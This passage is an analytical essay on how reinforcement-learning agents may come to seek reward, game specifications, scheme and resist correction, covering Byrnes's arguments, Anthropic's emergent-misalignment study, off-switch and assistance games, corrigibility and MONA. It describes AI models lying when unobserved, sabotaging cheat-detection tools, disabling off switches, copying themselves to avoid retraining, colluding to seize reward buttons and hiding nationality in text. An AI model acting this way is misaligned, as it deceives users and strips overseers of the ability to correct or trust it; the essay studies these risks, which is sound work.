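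Turner now considers reward-seeking somewhat more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are pretrained on text about reward and AIs that chase it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably pursues reward over doing the task. Anthropic once led a Claude model through a series of increasingly serious cheats, and the model rewrote its own reward function in far fewer than 1 percent of trials. This is decent evidence about that model, which was much weaker than current ones.

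### The button and the wire

Byrnes takes a position between the two. The agents he studies would come to want noticeable things in the world that have usually come just before reward. If a person rewards such an agent by pressing a red button on the wall, it will want the button pressed, and it will take control of the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even though that would produce the same reward.

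A commenter on Byrnes's post found this fragile. The commenter suggested that a dull agent might be content with videos of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and an even smarter one would notice the wire and then its own reward circuit. Byrnes answered that the videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward follows them. He assumes that the agent fully understands the wire, but understanding it wouldn't make the agent want to short it, just as knowing how cocaine works doesn't make anyone an addict. Shorting the wire would destroy the thing the agent values most and leave the agent no longer caring about it, so the plan is terrible by the agent's present values.

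The commenter then argued that people care about the real world because evolution did much of the learning for them, and that an agent trained only by its own rewards would still drift towards the wire. The two did not settle this, but both expect the agent to become addicted if it ever touches the wire, even by accident.

Another commenter doubted that an agent would learn to force people to praise it, since it would be too weak to get away with this while its values were forming, and people would complain whenever it tried. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program to learn early on that losing its queen is bad and so never discover a queen sacrifice. Good learners revise such rules when an exception works better. His reply is convincing for an agent that keeps exploring, but an agent that had settled values and protected them from change might never look for the exception.

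This dispute matters less for safety than for choosing a remedy. An agent that wants the button pressed and an agent that wants reward itself would both take the button away from the user, but hiding the wire does nothing to stop the one that wants the button pressed.

### When thinking about reward pays

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the question into one about competition. At each attempt, a model either reasons about how its work will be graded or just does the task with whatever tricks it has learned for tasks of that sort. Its expected reward in one training environment is:

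p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₂

p is the chance that the model reasons about the grading, s₁ is its average reward when it does, and s₂ is its average reward when it doesn't. Suppose p starts at 0.001, s₁ at 0.6 and s₂ at 0.4. Training raises p because reasoning about the grading earns more reward. But in 999 of 1,000 attempts the model uses local tricks instead, and training reinforces those too, so s₂ also rises and may reach s₁ while p is still tiny. The model would then earn a high reward while hardly ever reasoning about the grading.

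Training in more environments favors reasoning about grading over tricks specific to one environment. Such tricks may be useless in the next environment, whereas working out what the grader rewards is useful everywhere, so practice in one environment helps in all of them. The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reasoning about grading outcompetes the tricks. In its simulations, with up to 10,000 environments, critical diversity rose as the starting p fell, following a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. If a tenfold drop in p quadrupled the critical diversity, for instance, a hundredfold drop would multiply it by sixteen. Enough variety in training can therefore overcome a low starting tendency to think about reward.

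This result depends heavily on its author's assumptions. In the clearest example, the author assumes that reasoning about reward transfers well between environments and that local skills hardly transfer at all. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The author calls the assumptions possibly unrealistic and wants to test them on small language models built for the purpose. But the post mentions that reasoning about reward has already appeared, without anyone aiming for it, in models examined for an earlier paper on scheming.

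The model does not separate good outcomes from bad ones, a point Byrnes asked about in the comments. For example, a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation by considering what a good grader would want there.

The model has mixed implications for experience-driven agents. A general-purpose assistant would train on a huge variety of tasks, and under the two-level scheme its reward function would also keep changing. An agent that pursued any fixed correlate of reward would stop earning reward after some of those changes, while one that pursued whatever the reward network currently scores highly would keep earning it. But Silver's planned superlearner would start without human data, and so without the concept of a grader, which makes its starting p about as low as it could be.

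For the same reasons, training could also favour motives other than wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seekers seriously should also take seriously AIs with similar motives, whose risks differ. For example, an assistant might care about staying installed on the user's phone, which would lead to high ratings now but quite different behaviour when the user tried to delete it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend heavily on which strategies a model happens to try at the start, because strategies that succeed early get more practice. Developers of language models therefore have some influence over the outcome, and much more than someone who starts from random weights, because they choose what a model learns before its reinforcement learning begins.

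### Lying and getting caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes makes a more general argument about which goals reward would favour. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Almost every reward function in use is behaviorist, and so is the one Silver and Sutton sketch. Like the penalty for cheating, such a reward function punishes only the lies that somebody catches, so Byrnes expects agents to learn to avoid getting caught.

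Suppose the health assistant gains 1 point for a lie the user never discovers and loses 10 for a lie the user discovers. The user can check on 90 of 100 occasions.

| Policy | Points on the 90 checkable occasions | Points on the other 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie every time | −900 | 10 | −890 |
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie only when the user can't check | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that never lies earns no more reward than one that lies only when the user can't check. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because the selective liar never incurs it. This assumes the agent can tell when the user can check. If it can't, each lie loses it 8.9 points on average, so honesty scores higher. The same penalty can therefore make a weak agent honest but leave a strong one lying whenever the user can't check.

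One of the eight objections Byrnes considers is that developers could set traps, giving the agent a seemingly safe chance to misbehave and punishing it if it does. He replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape a few times and suffered for it. If a riot left the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner would leave rather than wait for the police, because the earlier punishments taught the prisoner which escapes fail without teaching that freedom is bad.

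The comparison to a prisoner is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment. An agent early in training has no settled wish to break rules, and traps at that stage might keep it from forming one. But the traps would have to catch nearly every violation, because each successful lie makes the agent more likely to form that wish.

Another objection is that "follow the rules" is a simpler policy than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so agents should learn it first. Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning agents easily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, they learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when the ghosts turn blue.

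He is more open to the suggestion that the reward function could become smarter along with the agent, perhaps with other AIs as monitors. He had argued that an agent would gradually go from leaving out an awkward detail to covering its tracks. After criticism in the comments, he conceded that good monitors might prevent this, and he no longer treats the argument as decisive. He still expects monitors to miss some cases, and thinks an agent rewarded in those cases would go on wanting to break rules unnoticed.

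Byrnes's conclusion that visible-behaviour rewards are "doomed" to produce scheming is stronger than his argument supports. The table shows that reward doesn't favour honesty on occasions nobody can check, but not that an agent will find the selective policy, and Byrnes says that reinforcement learning generally fails to find the best policy in a complex world. An agent that learned honesty early might carry it over to the unchecked occasions, as the CoinRun agent carried over its habit of running right. Goal misgeneralisation would then work in the user's favour. Byrnes considers this unlikely in an agent that keeps learning, because each unnoticed lie will teach it that lying brings reward.

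### Too much shaping and too little

If longer training makes an agent's values fit a faulty reward ever more closely, designers could stop the fitting at some point. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) examines this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people do. The agent it describes has two learning processes. One improves the agent's world model. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what the agent expects but not what it wants. The other adjusts the agent's desires, meaning its value function, towards the reward function.

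Designers over-sculpt when they let the second process run until the agent exploits every flaw in the reward, which is specification gaming. If they stop it while the agent's desires still differ from what they wanted, they under-sculpt, which leaves goal misgeneralisation. If the fitness assistant's designers freeze its value function before it has ever faked a reading, it will keep preferring plan B. But it will also keep valuing walks if the user breaks a leg, however much the user complains.

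Stopping early works only if the agent learns the right desire before the wrong one, which Byrnes doubts. The agent may well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the annoyance of someone who has caught it is immediate and visible. So he thinks designers would have to block some changes in the agent's desires and allow others, but he has no general method for choosing which. One idea is to make rewards depend on the agent's thoughts.

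The agent may also block changes to its own goals. Byrnes gives the example of someone several years into working on nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. An agent with long-term goals would have the same reason to avoid experiences that might change those goals. This is welcome if the goals are good, but if they aren't, the outer level of the two-level scheme can no longer correct them, because a new reward function can only change an agent that lets its experience change it.

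Freezing an agent's desires could also cause problems in new situations. Suppose designers make an agent want human flourishing and then fix that desire in place. When a new technology raises a question that the concept of flourishing never covered, a person can imagine the outcome and notice how they feel about it. But Byrnes fears that the agent would have only its old associations with "flourishing" and would extend them in ways people find bizarre.

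A commenter objected that Anthropic's Claude models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions learned from text. The commenter also doubted that innate feeling matters as much as Byrnes supposes, because for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong until argument and culture changed their minds. Byrnes had anticipated part of the objection in a footnote, saying that strange scenarios are not really new to a model trained on an internet full of science fiction. The commenter's historical point seems right to the extent that culture extends compassion far beyond instinct. But it offers little reassurance about an agent built without human data, which would have neither the instinct nor the culture.

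### Kindness by imitation

Most people who use a chatbot find it pleasant and see no sign that it is plotting against them. Byrnes agrees about present models, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he credits pre-training. A model that learns to predict human text directly copies the behavior it observes there. If people tend to answer a sad message kindly, the model does too, without needing a reason to.

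An agent that learns only from reward has no such mechanism. Byrnes gives the example of someone watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if they want some, but watching doesn't make them want to queue. In the same way, an agent could learn exactly what makes people suffer without caring whether they suffer. Most people do copy and care about others, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives in the brain's reward function, and nobody yet knows how to write those drives in code.

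He estimates that imitation accounts for about 99 percent of a language model's competence. As an illustration, he guesses that a model with random weights would write a correct proof of a hard mathematical result with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, rising to 0.1 percent after pre-training, 1 percent after training on human feedback and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In factors of ten, pre-training supplies 47 out of about 49.5, so his figures give 95 percent. A larger problem is that the estimate measures the source of a model's skill rather than of its character. In his example, reinforcement learning multiplies the success rate by thirty, and it could change how a model treats people just as much.

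Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on tasks to make a model's kindness depend more on whether kindness helps it succeed. He drew this as pie charts without numbers, so the percentages here are only illustrative. Suppose that after pre-training, 60 percent of a model's behaviour is kind and would stay kind, 5 percent is kind only when that helps it succeed, and 35 percent is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the last group but doesn't distinguish between the first two, so they grow to 92 and 8 percent, still a ratio of about twelve to one. Reinforcement learning on tasks then favours whatever succeeds, which shifts the balance towards the conditional kindness. His account fits reports that models with more of this training lied and cheated more than the generation before them.

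His claim about agents without human data is harder to test, because nobody has built one that is capable enough and deals with people. Game-playing programs trained from scratch show no concern for their opponents, but their games gave them no occasion to. Temporal-difference learning gives value to whatever tends to precede reward. An assistant whose reward depended on its user's well-being for years would probably come to value signs of well-being for their own sake, as the button-trained agent values the button. "Indifferent" is therefore too strong a word for such an agent at first. Byrnes's better point is that nothing would keep this attachment stable. Once the assistant found something that predicted reward more reliably than the user's well-being, continued learning would shift its values toward that.

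### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) shows how quickly reinforcement learning can change a model that began with human data. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheats, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

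At the same point in training, the model began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, and the tools it produced were 65 percent as effective as those from a normal model. When asked what its goals were, it reasoned in half of its answers about hiding its real aims behind a friendly reply.

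Ordinary safety training on human feedback fixed only part of this. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the safety training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This may be worse than no fix for a company that tests its models mainly by chatting with them, because those tests would miss the remaining misbehavior. The result also fits Byrnes's view that such training selects for good conduct in the situations people examine.

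Changing the instructions during reinforcement learning worked much better. The researchers told the model to cheat whenever it could, saying this would help them understand their training environments. It still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and has started using it to train Claude.

The reward was the same with and without the instruction, and the model cheated nearly as much either way, but the instruction changed what the cheating meant. In human writing, people who cheat against the rules are often dishonest in other ways, whereas cheating on request isn't a sign of dishonesty. The model had probably absorbed this pattern, so learning to cheat without the instruction also made it more dishonest in other ways. If so, human data was a source of bad conduct as well as good, which Byrnes's account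 of kindness by imitation leaves out.

This makes it harder to predict how an agent trained from scratch would behave. It would have no concept of what cheaters are like, so learning to fake a step count might not lead it to sabotage anything else. But it also wouldn't understand an instruction permitting the faking, so its designers would lose one of the few easy remedies that have worked on language models.

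## Correcting the agent while it runs

An agent that picks up a bad goal does limited damage if people can still change that goal. Silver and Sutton's case for safety rests mostly on this. They accept that experience-driven agents increase some risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, but they expect safety benefits that a fixed system can't offer.

### Distress, paperclips and slow experiments

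An agent that learns can adapt when something like a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a program that never learns keeps behaving as it did before. Silver and Sutton think a learning agent could also recognise when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change that behaviour. The fitness assistant, for example, could detect that its user was exhausted and drop the late runs.

The reward function can adapt too. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI that turns the whole Earth over to making paperclips because that is its only goal. Silver and Sutton answer that under the two-level scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They point out that people do the same for each other when they revise a target that somebody has gamed. They write that bad reward functions can "often be incrementally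 corrected over time by trial and error", but that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver used the same paperclip example in his answer about distress on a 2025 DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes. He said the system would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips", but added that "we're not there yet". In his example, the system also has the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces that goal.

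The last safety claim in Silver and Sutton's essay is that the time needed for physical experiments "may provide a natural brake" on AI that improves itself. Even a drug designed by AI, for example, needs trials that take time. The claim is plausible for drugs and materials, but much less so for research done on computers. AlphaProof, their leading example, generated a hundred million proofs without any physical experiments. Slow results also delay correction, because people can't object to a harm that hasn't shown up yet.

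A drawback of adaptability is that it would also let an agent get around its off switch. Silver and Sutton want agents that can "learn to circumvent malfunctioning hardware", and an off switch that keeps interrupting rewarding work affects an agent in much the same way as a faulty part.

### Repair by retraining

Engineers already correct agents by watching them, editing the reward or the training environment, and training them again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". His example is an agent that was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and scored points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course. Its designers could reward it for passing waypoints or remove the targets it was circling to hit.

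Byrnes considers this a great approach for now. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to work around its programmers as it would any other obstacle, much as a person packs a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. An agent that expects its programmers to retrain it when they see certain behaviour can hide that behaviour, gather resources and copy itself to other computers.

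Resisting correction takes a good deal of capability. The agent has to know that people can change it, predict what would make them do so, and find a plan that would withstand their attempt to change it. It also needs a way to carry out the plan, such as access to other machines.

Resisting correction also requires a goal that differs from what the programmers want and that the correction would interfere with. The incentive to resist depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. If the health assistant earns 1 point a day, everything after today is worth 9 points to it when its daily discount factor γ is 0.9, and 999 points when γ is 0.999. The assistant with the higher γ has over a hundred times as much to lose from being switched off tonight. An aim that it can't achieve while switched off is enough to give it a reason to stay on, even without an instinct for survival.

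Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years, so the long horizon is a deliberate part of their design. The doubtful part of Byrnes's argument is his prediction that the change from useful product to serious threat would come "rather sharply". Agents with middling ability would presumably try to deceive people and fail, which would give some warning. Byrnes expects developers to waste that warning by training away the clumsy attempts, concluding that they had solved the problem and carrying on.

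A commenter on his post thought the outcome depends on when the loop fails. If it fails before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. If it fails long afterwards, AI systems will have had time to help solve the problem. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet be trusted with alignment research. Another commenter objected that companies have not learned from earlier failures and keep deploying predictably unsafe systems.

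Byrnes doubts that commercial pressure would force a solution. A company could ask an AI to earn a billion dollars, wait until the money was in the bank, check that nothing improper had happened, and only then press a reward button. It could also add an undo function that reversed the training from any press it regretted. This would work well until the AI could seize the button, and keeping the button in a guarded bunker would only postpone that. The method would also work poorly for getting help with alignment, because the AI would learn to produce arguments that convince the person at the button, and wrong arguments often convince people.

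### The off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley used a small game to study whether a capable agent would ever have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

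Suppose the health assistant is evaluating a marathon programme. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the programme being worth +10 to the user and 0.4 to it being worth −20, because the user might hate it or get hurt.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a user who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the user blocks the programme whenever it is bad.

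The assistant defers to the user and has no incentive to disable its off switch, because the user's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an assistant never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better if it is unsure whether acting is right.

Real users make mistakes. If the user judges wrongly one time in five, a good programme goes ahead 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 and is still the best option, but that changes as the assistant becomes more confident.

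| Chance that the programme is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the fallible user, the assistant defers only when it puts the chance that the action is good between about 33 and 89 percent. Below that range it drops the action without asking, and above it the assistant acts whatever the user says. The range is wider when the user makes fewer mistakes. If the user errs only one time in twenty, the upper limit rises to about 97 percent. But an assistant that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and less by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

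If the assistant's confidence is justified, ignoring the user benefits the user on average. But if the assistant is certain when the true chance is still 0.6, it gets an average of −2 by acting, compared with 3.2 for deferring.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is in the bottom row of the table from the start. Its reward function defines what is good for it, so it can be uncertain about how well a plan will score but not about whether the score is the right one. Silver and Sutton's inner level works this way. Their outer level can change the reward function later, but the current agent has no incentive to favor the change.

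### Treating the reward as evidence

In 2016, the same Berkeley group described a more general version of the off-switch game. In this version, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to work it out from what the person does, says and corrects, while already trying to help. If the person makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn that the person wants coffee, not try to get coffee for itself.

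The person also has a reason to teach. Someone who wants the robot to learn quickly may demonstrate the task in the most informative way rather than the most efficient one.

A written reward function can count as evidence too. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the robot assumes that the designer chose a formula that worked well in the situations the designer had in mind:

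P(written formula | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true reward earned by following the formula in those situations)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β again measures how reliably the person chooses well. The group's example is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava. The designer's reward formula gives no useful value for lava, because any value would have worked equally well on grass and dirt. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight across the lava, while one that considers all the rewards the designer might have meant, and plans for the bad ones, goes around. In the group's simulations, planning this way made the robot much less likely to enter the lava.

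The fitness assistant was in a similar position with its sleep-heavy and heart-heavy weights, which disagree about plan C, the hard interval training.

| | Reward if the user cares most about sleep | Reward if the user cares most about heart health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B (walks) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Plan C (intervals) | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Ask, then pick the better plan | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

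An assistant that considers both sets equally likely should ask, provided the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.08. If it can't ask and wants to avoid the worst case, it should stay with the walks, which never score below 0.61. But such caution also steers the agent away from new things that would have turned out well.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the agent has to plan its actions while reasoning about every goal the person might have. For years, researchers could solve only very small ones. In 2025, Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others presented AssistanceZero, which plays an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like.

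AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero's network estimates which moves are promising and how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the user will do next and what reward an action will bring, given everything the user has done so far. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures before it places or removes a block. If the user knocks down part of a wall the assistant has built, the predictions change because the user's action gives information about the goal.

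The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that an agent can be uncertain about the goal and still be useful, which had been reasonable to doubt. It is weaker evidence about control, because success meant matching a target building, which is easy to measure, and nobody in the game had to stop an assistant that had an incentive to continue.

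### When the true goal is missing from the list

An agent in an assistance game starts with a prior, a list of possible reward functions and how likely each one is. In a 2018 paper, Ryan Carey showed that the agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if the designers get the prior wrong.

Suppose the health assistant's list of reward functions contains every possible weighting of heart health, sleep and steps, but nothing about the user's friendships. The user tries to switch the assistant off because the training leaves no time for friends. No reward function on the list explains this, so the assistant attributes the attempt to human error. After a year of data, it may be nearly certain that its programme is worth +10, and it then overrules the user for the reason shown in the off-switch table.

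More learning makes this worse. The assistant defers only because it is uncertain which goal on the list is right, and each piece of data reduces that uncertainty. The true goal was never on the list, so no amount of data can raise its probability.

Designers could make the list much longer, or have the agent treat a run of corrections it can't explain as a sign that something is missing from it. Both should help, but the second requires a model of how often people make mistakes, which the designers can also get wrong. Carey suggested it would be safer if obedience to a shutdown command required only one small, carefully checked component to work, rather than the entire prior and reward model.

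The off-switch result also doesn't apply to a two-level scheme that rewards user satisfaction. An agent rewarded for the user's approval gains by coaxing the user into approving, even if it is uncertain about many other things.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the broader problem its usual name in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. It lets them shut it down or change it, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and tries to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. It also makes sure that any new systems it builds can be corrected.

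Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the health assistant would earn an expected 100 points over the coming year if left on and nothing if switched off, and it estimates a 30 percent chance that the user will press the switch. Disabling the switch then raises its expected reward by 30 points.

Rewarding the assistant for being switched off is an obvious remedy, but the size of the reward matters. If the assistant expects 100 points from continuing and gets 150 for being switched off, it gains 50 whenever the user presses the switch, so it will try to annoy the user into pressing it. If it gets exactly 100, it has no reason to prefer either outcome. Stuart Armstrong proposed this equal-reward version, in which a correction term always makes up the difference between what the assistant expects if it continues and what it expects if people stop it.

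An assistant that is indifferent to being switched off doesn't resist it, which is an advantage. But it also wouldn't give up any reward to repair a broken off switch, and it would have no reason to include an off switch in any helper program it wrote. Soares and colleagues found no scheme that met all their requirements.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower problem in 2016, which they called safe interruptibility. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, somebody has to stop the robot and carry it in. Suppose fetching boxes is worth 10, sorting them is worth 6, and it rains half the time. A robot that averages over its interruptions will value going outside at 5, so the interruptions will unintentionally teach it to stay indoors, even on dry days.

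Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Some methods update their estimates using the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it. Q-learning instead updates as if the best available action will come next, so being forced back inside doesn't lower the robot's estimate for working outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a related method, Sarsa, becomes so with a small change. The interruptions must still leave the agent enough free experience to learn the task.

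The result removes a bias that interruptions would otherwise train into an agent. It doesn't address Byrnes's concern, which is an agent that reasons about the switch and plans around it. It is also in tension with the claim that an agent should notice people's displeasure and adapt. If the user stops the assistant while it is proposing a run, Silver and Sutton want the system to learn from that, while safe interruptibility requires the agent's estimates to stay the same. The two could be compatible if an interruption affected only the outer level, changing the reward function without teaching the assistant to avoid being interrupted.

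### Sutton's case against control

All this research assumes that people should be able to correct AI. Sutton thinks much of the demand for control is misplaced. In a speech in May 2025, a month after the essay with Silver appeared, he complained of "many calls to centralized control of AI". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that his examples included limits on computing power and letters asking to pause AI "or to align them to people's goals". He considers these demands "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people's speech or trade, and thinks both are driven by fear.

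In Singapore the next month, Sutton said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) also quotes him proposing instead to leave AIs as they are and "change the world in which they live" so that they find cooperation natural. The abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, still argues that for people and AI alike "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety and seek decentralized cooperation".

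Sutton reasonably fears that a government or company able to correct every AI agent in the world would abuse that enormous power. But who controls the off switch is a separate question from whether it works, and letting users stop their own health assistants is about as decentralised as control can be. Sutton's objection to aligning AI with people's goals is also hard to reconcile with the essay he had just published, whose goal is agents that people can steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours".

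Sutton also asked an audience whether AIs were really threatening anyone, given that "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that Sutton's essay with Silver is full of predictions about agents that don't exist yet, based on how their algorithms work, and that people can predict such agents' motives in the same way.

Byrnes also doubted that cooperation would arise on its own. Europeans arriving in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade, but many of them profited more by killing or enslaving the people there and taking what they had. Working adults could rob their frail parents, but they don't because they care about them. Whether the stronger party cooperates depends on its motives, so Byrnes wants researchers to work on those motives. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship,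 and overlooks the option of building it to treat people well. He does not accuse Sutton of wanting human extinction.

Sutton's remarks are consistent with this reply. He said in Singapore that people who grow up where "it is not rational to cooperate" will not cooperate. By the same reasoning, an agent so capable that it no longer needed anything from people would not cooperate with them. Sutton could answer that no agent would become that capable, since he and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they expect many separate minds, none able to learn everything. Many agents of similar strength might well keep each other in check, which would protect the agents. But it would protect people only if people still had something to bargain with, or if some of the agents cared about them.

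In September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on what kind of future he had in mind. Sutton argued that a handover to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody runs the world from a single point of view, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go your way, and recommended focusing on more local goals. He doesn't expect people to become irrelevant, and told Sequoia Capital that the world would become more interesting for them.

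Patel accepted all four steps but not the attitude. He said good parents try to raise their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their careers, and that people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

Michael Cohen argued in 2022 that advanced agents would seize their reward. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen adds that taking complete control of the reward would require blocking human control. Cohen lists several remedies, such as shorter planning horizons, but thinks they all make a system less capable. Companies that used them would fall behind those that didn't, so Cohen expects that countries will have to coordinate. This political conclusion is the opposite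 of Sutton's, and Sutton would presumably count it among the calls for centralised control.

Sutton agreed with Patel on one principle, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This principle requires more of AI design than Sutton suggests in his speeches, because people can refuse a change only if the agent bringing it about stops when they tell it to.

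## Other designs for the reward function

Silver and Sutton's scheme rewards an agent for results its user likes and lets it plan as far ahead as it can to get them. Other researchers would limit how far ahead the agent plans, have a language model do the scoring, keep the reward function permanently fixed, or let the reward depend on what the agent is thinking.

### A button on the wall

The simplest design is a reward button, which a company might promise to press once its AI has earned a billion dollars. Steven Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, but he works through it in *Reward button alignment* because he expects people to try it. He thinks a button press is an unusually easy goal to install because the agent can see each press, whereas no visible event marks an abstract aim like being helpful. The developers would let the agent learn about the world, turn its other rewards down or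 off, and then press the button a few times while it watched. They would also need a record of keeping their promises to press it.

A commenter doubted that the agent would keep craving the button, since human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have other drives that compete with the craving, while an agent with its other drives switched off would have none. His answer holds only if developers can switch off a drive such as curiosity without harming the agent's abilities, which he thinks they can do.

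Developers could get help with AI safety by having one copy of the agent propose a plan and another criticize it, then rewarding whichever copy is more convincing. But both copies would gain more by working together to seize the reward buttons.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom suggested rewarding the agent with secret number sequences instead of button presses. The developers could destroy the sequences if the agent tried to steal them. The next sequence would always be worth 99 percent of everything the agent could still gain, so hardly any scheme would justify even a slightly higher risk of losing it. Byrnes considers this only marginally better than a button, partly because nobody knows how to give a trained agent such precise preferences.

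### Approval one step at a time

An agent has a reason to seize the button only if future presses matter to it now. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, removes that reason. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, instead of for the discounted return:

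MONA total = r₁ + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. Suppose the health assistant has three options, and γ is 1 to keep the sums simple.

| Action | Reward now | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a walk | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tell the user that exhaustion means progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
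| Suggest an odd routine that works for unknown reasons | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The overseer doesn't approve the second action because they see no way it would help, even if they don't recognise it as manipulation. The flattering ratings it brings next week don't count. The third action also gets no approval, although it would have been the best one for the user.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but nothing after that. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

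The researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. This pattern held on average over ten training runs of each method. The researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, which makes the task less natural.

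In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without access to the applicant's nationality.

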